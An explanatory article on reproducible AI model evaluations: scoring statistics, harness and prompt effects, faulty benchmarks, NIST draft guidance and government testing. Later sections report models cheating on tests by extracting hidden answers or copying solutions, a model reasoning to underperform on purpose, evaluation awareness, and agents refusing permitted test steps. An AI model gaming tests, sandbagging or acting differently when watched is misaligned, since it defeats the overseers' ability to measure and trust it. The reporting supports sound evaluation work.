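# Reproducible evaluation standards for AI models and their use in dialogue between governments

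## What is a reproducible evaluation, and why do governments want one?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. It is meant to measure a capability, such as how well the model writes software, or a behaviour, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Developers publish evaluation results for their own models, and several governments now run evaluations too. An evaluation is reproducible if somebody else can run the same test and get the same result. Without this, an outsider has little reason to trust the result. Reproducibility matters most when the tester and the reader of the result have opposed interests, as rival states do.

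### From one question to one score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a simple example. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing centre and part of NIST, the national standards institute. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published its 2026 model tests as CAISI. In summer 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on nine capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many testers use. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

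A single question is called an item. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of ready-made tests, includes an item about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick the energy gap that would let a physicist tell them apart. (States that live so briefly have no sharp energy. The energy of the shorter-lived one is spread over about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴, is larger.) The item is part of a prompt, which is the whole text the model receives. Here the prompt also includes an instruction to reply with one letter from A to D and nothing else.

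The evaluator also has to choose the model settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, and other settings limit the length of an answer or the amount of reasoning before it. CAISI used the values that Z.ai recommends. It also had to choose which copy of the model to test. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and test the same copy. CAISI downloaded the model and, on its own cloud servers, ran a compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve to its users.

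A program called a harness sends each item to the model, gives the model tools if the task needs them, and records the model's output. CAISI does much of this work with *Inspect*, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's office for testing advanced AI.

The last component is the scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, the program only has to compare a letter with the answer key, which *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes as the easy case. Competition mathematics is nearly as easy to score, since the program can match whole numbers, as in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*. Free-text answers are harder, and testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. Inspect Evals' *FrontierScience* uses an LLM judge with a published prompt, and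 CAISI also ran that implementation on GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company's documentation of its own runs, so the score corresponds to 181 correct answers. The ± 2.0 matches the usual standard error, which a reader can recompute as the square root of 0.914 × 0.086 / 198, or 0.020. It estimates how far the score would typically move with a different 198 questions of the same kind. Opus 4.8, from the US company Anthropic, scored 90.9 per cent, one correct answer fewer, which is too small a difference to rank the two models. NIST has proposed a more complex statistical method, illustrated with data from 22 models, that in many cases estimates the uncertainty more precisely.

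These choices (items, prompts, model settings, tools, scoring and analysis) make up the evaluation protocol. CAISI published a good part of its protocol, but a second team would still have to guess at some of it. CAISI printed the prompt for its mathematics benchmarks but not the one for GPQA Diamond, and it did not state how many times the model attempted each question. The number was probably one, since the GPQA scores of all five models in its results table correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* defaults to four runs, and Liquid AI makes five attempts.

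### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again, within stated error, using the same protocol and equipment. It is reproducible if a different team gets it, within stated error, by following the published protocol. Two results are comparable if testers produced and scored them similarly enough that a difference between the results reflects a difference between the models.

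The allowance for error is necessary even on a single machine. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model's answers vary even with the temperature at zero, for example because of the way a provider batches requests. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, belong to the Network, which works on common methods for AI testing.

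CAISI's mathematics scores show how a result could be repeatable but not reproducible. Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. With that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Without it, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower. If CAISI had not disclosed the prompt, it could still have rerun the test and got roughly the same score, so the result would have been repeatable. But a laboratory in Shanghai, working from the published report with its own prompt, might have scored nearer 90 per cent and reported that it could not reproduce the American result.

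Its score would not have been comparable with CAISI's either, and two results can both be sound without being comparable. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* uses 45 questions from the same mock contest, with a different prompt and a model-based scorer. Even if Epoch's score for one model and CAISI's for another were each exactly reproducible, the gap between them would be poor evidence about which model is better at mathematics.

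The Network recommends scoring every model identically, with the same criteria and the same graders. Its advice on prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what a model can do has to find a prompt that works for that model, as CAISI did with Z.ai's model. This is called capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows what the model can do at the level the test is meant to measure. It makes documentation more important, because readers can't assume that two models received the same prompt.

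Official texts use these terms loosely. In the Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable", but the explanation that follows describes letting others replicate the results, which is reproducibility in the sense above.

### What a reproducible score can miss

A team can follow a protocol exactly and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, a term that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces to psychological testing. Mathematical reasoning is a construct that testers can't measure directly as they would a person's height, a comparison from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They therefore rely on indirect signs. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and less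 strongly with scores for unrelated abilities. The tasks should also cover the important parts of the ability, not only those that are easy to grade.

CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result for V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, but the two disagreed about how capable the model was. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about level with US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44 against 60 on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. If CAISI is right, anyone who took GPQA Diamond for a measure of general capability would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a reproducible result.

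CAISI's own figure also rests on choices. To get from many benchmarks to one number, it fits a statistical model borrowed from school examinations, in which AI model $i$, with ability $\theta_i$, solves task $j$, of difficulty $\delta_j$, with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On the resulting scale V4 Pro came out at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, and 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A different weighting could produce a different lag. CAISI committed itself to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it leaves open whether these are the right benchmarks for "capability". And two of the nine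 it ran on V4 Pro, PortBench among them, are not public, so DeepSeek cannot rerun them.

External validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test, is a separate concern. CAISI put 30 hacking requests to GLM-5.2, each with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, without the malicious framing, and the model refused none. A reader who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged how GLM-5.2 responds to a hacker who does not state a malicious purpose. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Reproducing the test does not correct for this, because if the prompt contains cues that reveal the test, every laboratory that runs the protocol will get the same misleading score.

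### Capability, safeguard and propensity

The hacking requests belong to a safeguard evaluation, which measures how well a developer's protections stop people from misusing a model. A capability evaluation, such as GPQA Diamond, measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score" alongside the capability benchmarks. A Chinese official could rerun that test exactly, get the same score and still reject its premise.

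A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test and a success in a safeguard test, so a protocol has to state which protections were active. In its capability tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of three US models that had system-level safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. For its safeguard tests, it used the public versions of US models. An outsider can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public benchmarks on it, but cannot obtain the models behind the American capability scores in the same table. Lacking those models probably makes little difference when checking scores for school mathematics, but it could make a large difference for hacking skills, where safeguards cause refusals.

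### Guidance, standards and law

Governments and expert bodies set out how to run an evaluation in documents that vary widely in how binding they are. Guidance is advice that nobody has to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

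A standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through a formal procedure. NIST's guidance, however good, is not a standard unless such a body adopts it. In a pilot project, NIST writes "zero drafts", including one on AI testing, and submits them to standards bodies, which will probably change them before adoption. In China, the most important body is TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which writes most of the country's AI safety standards. Standards are often voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them.

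The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers and can enforce the duties. Developers can show that they meet them by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. According to a footnote in the Network's *Best Practice*, model evaluations under the code should demonstrate internal validity (flaws in the test itself do not explain the result), external validity and reproducibility. The American position is much weaker because, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

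### What governments want the results for

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests or agreed speed limits. She addresses this complaint to policymakers everywhere, and it covers at least three different needs.

One reason governments want reproducible evaluations is regulation. An authority that fines a developer or holds back a model has to expect the developer to dispute the test. If an independent laboratory can rerun the test, the parties can agree on the result fairly soon and move on to what it means. Much government testing is far from reproducible in this way. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its voluntary agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, and developers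 often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An outside laboratory cannot check CAISI's findings on those versions without the developer's help.

Allies want reproducible results mainly because testing is expensive. If the British institute can trust and rerun an American test, it can spend its money on a different one. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, as Transformer notes, and the Inspect software already gives them a common harness. Openness has limits even among allies. The Network lists how much testers should share about their methods as an unresolved question, since a full description of a test for a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce that capability.

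Rival governments have the most to gain from reproducible evaluations because they trust each other least. Beijing has no reason to take CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag on faith, particularly as NIST has tasked the centre with assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Washington would presumably be just as wary of a Chinese test that found American models unsafe. If each side could run the same protocol on its own computers, neither would have to trust the other's laboratory, which is why reproducibility comes up in connection with the two governments' AI dialogue. Such a protocol would work best for open-weight models and public test items, which are rarely the ones that worry security officials most.

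## Why do two testers get different results for the same model?

Two laboratories can run the same benchmark on the same model and publish different scores even if both do the work properly. Part of the difference is chance. The rest comes from choices each laboratory makes between loading the model and counting the correct answers, and one such choice can change a score by more than 30 points.

### How much of a difference is chance

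If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for a score of 70 per cent on 200 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. A rough 95 per cent interval extends two standard errors in each direction, from about 64 to 76 per cent.

As with CAISI's GPQA Diamond score, this error describes how much the score would vary with a new draw of similar questions. Two testers who use the same 200 questions should usually differ by less, depending on how consistently the model answers each question. Real models fall between two extremes. If a model gets the same 140 questions right every time, both testers will report exactly 70 per cent. If it has a 70 per cent chance of getting each question right, each tester's score has the full error of 3.2 points, and the difference between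 the two scores has an error of 4.6 points.

The same reasoning explains why testers should compare two models item by item. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent and model B 65 per cent on the same 200 questions. If a tester treats the scores as two separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. But many of the same questions will probably be hard for both models. If their results differ on only 20 questions, with only A right on 15 and only B right on 5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points and the lead is more than twice that. Comparing item by item removes most of the chance variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains. Outsiders cannot do this if a laboratory publishes only totals, because they need each model's result on every question.

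Rankings of several models can be less stable than they look. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently each recovered the same structure from a prompt, then recalculated the ranking many times with resampled prompts. The two worst models kept their places in 99 and 86 per cent of the recalculations, the top two in 68 per cent, and the middle four in 27 to 48 per cent. Two reasonable rules for merging repeated runs also gave different results for four of the eight models.

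### The model and the server

Two testers who name the same model may have tested different versions of it. A developer may keep several versions of a model, replace them without changing the product's name, and eventually withdraw them. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, used GPT and Gemini models as judges to score answers. When it replaced retired judges with newer models from the same families, the newer ones gave consistently lower scores to the same answers. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody else can rerun a test that depends on it.

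Open-weight models avoid that problem, but testers can still run them differently. For example, quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2 was quantised, so a laboratory that loads the full-precision parameters is not running quite the same model. It should check that the two versions score alike before blaming anyone for a discrepancy.

Servers and harnesses also limit a model's context length, the amount of text it can see at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With this harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored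 13.3 per cent on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI reports the two changes together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but other laboratories can repeat the comparison because the games are public.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, as the Network warns. The model should then always choose the most probable next word. But computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent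 Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that work in steps and use tools such as a browser) five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.

### Prompt, reasoning effort and harness

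CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 showed how much the prompt can affect a score. Rewording can also bias a score in one direction, so averaging over more questions does not remove the error. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that sensitivity to rewording systematically inflated or deflated benchmark scores, including those of GPT-4.1. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task. Many agents coped well with injected technical faults, such as failed connections, but did worse on reworded requests.

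Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, can matter even more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for the newer model at six effort levels and on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

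| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the model's reasoning effort shifts its score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but hardly affects it on the adapter. On the Standard harness, the model even scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. No fixed correction can therefore convert a score from one harness into a score on the other.

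The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are both correct. ARC Prize regards the first as the fair comparison between developers and the second as a measure of what Astra can do with its own developer's tools. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement, and according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including the site's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement but more than a third short of the maximum.

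An agent's results also depend on the tools in its harness. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which errors in using tools explained half or more of an agent's failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10 per cent. One study it cites found that hacking agents improved by a roughly constant amount each time the tester multiplied the amount of text they could process, so a laboratory that stops its agents early will report weaker results for the same model.

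Testers often discover these problems only by reading the logs, the records of what the agent did. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran 40 hacking exercises ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. The logs showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, and the scoring rule counted these refusals as failures. A keyword search for refusals missed many of them because models word their refusals differently.

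### How many attempts count

A tester can give a model several attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@k) or only if all of them do (pass^k). If a model has a 70 per cent chance at a task and makes five independent attempts, then

$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - 0.3^5 = 99.8\%, \qquad \text{pass}^5 = 0.7^5 = 16.8\%$$

Both figures describe the same behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between the two in practice, because agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. Someone worried about a hacker who can keep trying until an attack works will want the first figure, while a company that plans to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised will want the second.

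### Scoring

A fixed scoring rule gives the same result every time, but it can be consistently wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that caused testers to underestimate Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent.

LLM judges add variation of their own. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark on the same answers. The total moved by only about a point, but 21.2 per cent of the individual verdicts changed. A second laboratory could therefore reproduce the total but not the item-by-item results that a good comparison needs. Having the judge give only a label lowered the total by about four points.

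Judge models may disagree with each other more than one judge disagrees with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1 agreed with its own earlier verdict 86 per cent of the time, about as often as human graders agreed with each other in some earlier work. But judges that were each fairly consistent still disagreed with one another on many items, and the paper suggests that this could be a bigger problem than randomness. Two governments that each used a judge from their own country would presumably have this problem. Adding questions would not help much, because a judge that tends to favour one model's style will do so on every question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this part of the error falls only when more judges are added.

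Randomness in the agent and in the judge can together make a score very unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one test of tool use 23 times with the same 95 tasks and the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula above gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points for a new set of 95 tasks at the same average score, so rerunning identical tasks changed the result at least as much as replacing them should have. A likely reason is that the judge wrote new grading criteria for the same tasks in each run.

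### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Pro uses hidden tests to check whether a model can make changes to real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) to be broken, while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions left out requirements or misled the model, and some tests were so lenient that incomplete work could pass.

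OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's 30 per cent, but it apparently leaves out tasks that are too easy, so the two audits may not disagree by much. Models must be passing some of the tasks OpenAI counted as broken, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory, because the best pass rate reached 80.3 per cent. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70.

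Two testers can get different results for the same model when only one of them removes a benchmark's faulty questions. The faults don't cause disagreement by themselves, because they are the same for every tester. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, contained errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and accuracy was significantly higher than on the full set.

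Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to remove. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated an older benchmark after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce original solutions or exact details for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks or their solutions, but it does not show how many points each model gained as a result.

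If one tester uses the public questions and another writes new ones, a model that saw the public questions in training would score higher with the first tester. Testers can protect questions by holding them back until the final run, but the results are then less precise. If only 50 questions are available, a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of 6.5 points instead of 3.2. As with PortBench, outsiders also can't rerun the test.

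### Cheating and evaluation awareness

Agents can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it noticed models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

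Two laboratories with identical logs could publish results that differ by a factor of 24, depending on how they score attempts in which the model cheated. METR's standard practice is to count these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because several of the longest tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

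Counting cheating as failure could underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success measures how well the model exploits a badly secured test. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and it relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might have seen a different amount of cheating.

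METR noticed that Sol reasoned extensively about the test environment. Such evaluation awareness can make results depend on small details of the test setup. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A laboratory that named the folder differently would have removed that clue. A model may also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Testers find it hard to measure how awareness affects scores because they would need the same model, unaware of the test, as a comparison.

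### What NIST's statistical models separate

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) begins by distinguishing two meanings of "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that the test might have contained. A second tester who reruns the same questions is checking benchmark accuracy, while a government that wants to know how good a model is at chemistry cares about generalised accuracy.

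They recommend generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences. A simple version has the same form as the formula behind CAISI's capability scale, with an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It adds an assumption about the difficulty $\delta_i$ of question $i$:

$$\delta_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The question difficulties follow a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$. "Mixed" means the analyst estimates each ability separately but treats the questions as random draws from a larger population.

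The method also divides the variation in results into two parts. If $p_i$ is one model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $p$ is the average of these chances, then

$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The first term is the model's inconsistency on the same question, and the second is the difference between questions. Only the first causes random variation when a second tester reruns the same test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes a group of models that averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logic. The models answered the table questions more consistently from one run to the next, although those questions differed more from one another. A second laboratory should therefore expect its score to be closer to the first laboratory's on the table questions.

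NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimated scores on GPQA Diamond were close to the simple averages, but the usual standard error was too large for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalised accuracy, though repeated trials narrowed the interval and the mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the GPQA Diamond questions themselves but not on the wider population of similar questions. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted how hard questions were for the models.

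This extra precision depends on three assumptions in the model above: the questions resemble random draws from the population of interest, their difficulties follow a bell curve, and answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random, and a group of questions based on one text could easily break the independence assumption. The method offers ways to check some of these assumptions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often looks unlike the human test data for which researchers developed closely related models in educational testing.

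A mixed model can estimate only the sources of variation that the tester varied. If every run uses the same harness, the tester can't separate its effect from the rest of the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore includes prompts and harnesses as sources of error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control loop around a model). The statistical model has a separate term for how well each AI model suits each scaffold on a given benchmark, because this can change a ranking even if the AI models' average abilities stay the same. These methods don't detect a leaked question or a wrong answer key that affects every run alike.

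### Reliability as something to measure

Most testers treat run-to-run variation as noise around the score. Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, treat it as a property of the agent. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench and on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing and files. For each task they calculated the success rate $p$ over five runs. An agent's consistency is then

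$$\text{consistency} = \text{average over all tasks of } (2p-1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The measure doesn't reflect how capable the agent is, so one that fails every task every time gets a perfect score.

The overall reliability score combined consistency with robustness to faults and rewording, and with how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Confidence estimates improved noticeably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so another scaffold could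 give different results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on an earlier round of tests on 14 models, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its draft guidance and to recommend that testers publish the variation on each task. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time. If the first agent fails a task in one laboratory and passes it in another, the two laboratories' protocols probably differ, but the same disagreement over the second agent could easily be chance.

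## What do the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union require?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, and it can fine those that don't. The United States has no such federal requirement, although NIST has drafted detailed advice on how to run a test. The United Kingdom relies on developers to hand over their models voluntarily.

| | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union |
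|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Nobody | Nobody | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they must document | No general duty; NIST recommends objectives, settings, uncertainty and results | No general duty | Evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Who may check | CAISI, by agreement with the developer | AI Security Institute, by agreement with the developer | AI Office and experts appointed by the Commission |
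| Is it binding? | No | No | Yes |

### NIST's draft guidance, stage by stage

The Princeton researchers commented on NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models, and third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop). It covers only tests in which software both sets the tasks and scores the answers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that these tests work best when tasks are structured and their answers are stable and easy to verify. They work less well for subjective tasks or for tasks that a person and a model do together.

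The first stage is to set an objective and choose benchmarks. Evaluators should write down the capability they want to measure and how they will use the result. For each benchmark, they should record what it measures and whether that is the capability itself or a proxy. For example, a government worried about hacking might choose exploit-writing tasks and record that they are a proxy for attacks on defended networks. The objective also affects which score to report. NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, so a tester might report pass@k or pass^k instead of the average.

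Evaluators also need to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a Swiss blog post, reports that the draft's precautions include the canary string, a unique sequence of characters in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files. A model that can't may still have been trained on the questions from a website that left the string out.

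The second stage is to design the protocol and run the test. NIST lists four design principles: comparability, external validity, cost control and getting good performance from the model. Comparability can conflict with performance, as GPT-6 Astra's results on two harnesses showed. Cost control matters because a model might otherwise outscore another simply by using more computing power. In one DCOD example, the tester limits an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output (a token is a word or part of one).

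According to Smith, CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because an agent with a browser may find the answers online. Evaluators should also document settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and the number of attempts per question. Contrary to this advice, CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 omits the number of attempts. Two further practices in this stage are tracking results over time and finding bugs in the test.

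The third stage covers analysis and reporting. Evaluators should give a standard error or a confidence interval, and consider both sources of chance variation that the statistical models in NIST's AI 800-3 separate. CAISI also warns that this calculation may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. For example, the standard error on GLM-5.2's mathematics score would not have shown that the score depended on Z.ai's prompt. Evaluators should also share details and data, and limit their claims to what the test can support. They could report that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond with the settings used, but not that it is an expert in chemistry.

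If an evaluator followed all of this advice, a second laboratory could probably reproduce most of the results. But the draft is weakest on the evidence a distrustful laboratory would most want. It recommends only that evaluators "consider" publishing results for each question alongside the totals, and it classes releasing transcripts (the full records of what a model did) as an emerging practice. Without results for each question, an outsider who gets a different total cannot tell which questions caused the difference.

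### The comments on the draft

The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST had apparently not issued a final version by early December. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, but several commenters published their own. The draft already has some influence abroad, as the Network (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to it for advice on testing agents.

In their comment, Princeton University researchers asked for repeated runs, and they also wanted NIST to make reliability a design principle of its own and to treat transcripts as a precondition for any meaningful safety evaluation. In their tests on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which they could see only in the transcripts. They also asked for a warning about faulty answer keys. If an agent confidently solves a task but is marked wrong, the tester will conclude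 that the agent is overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better.

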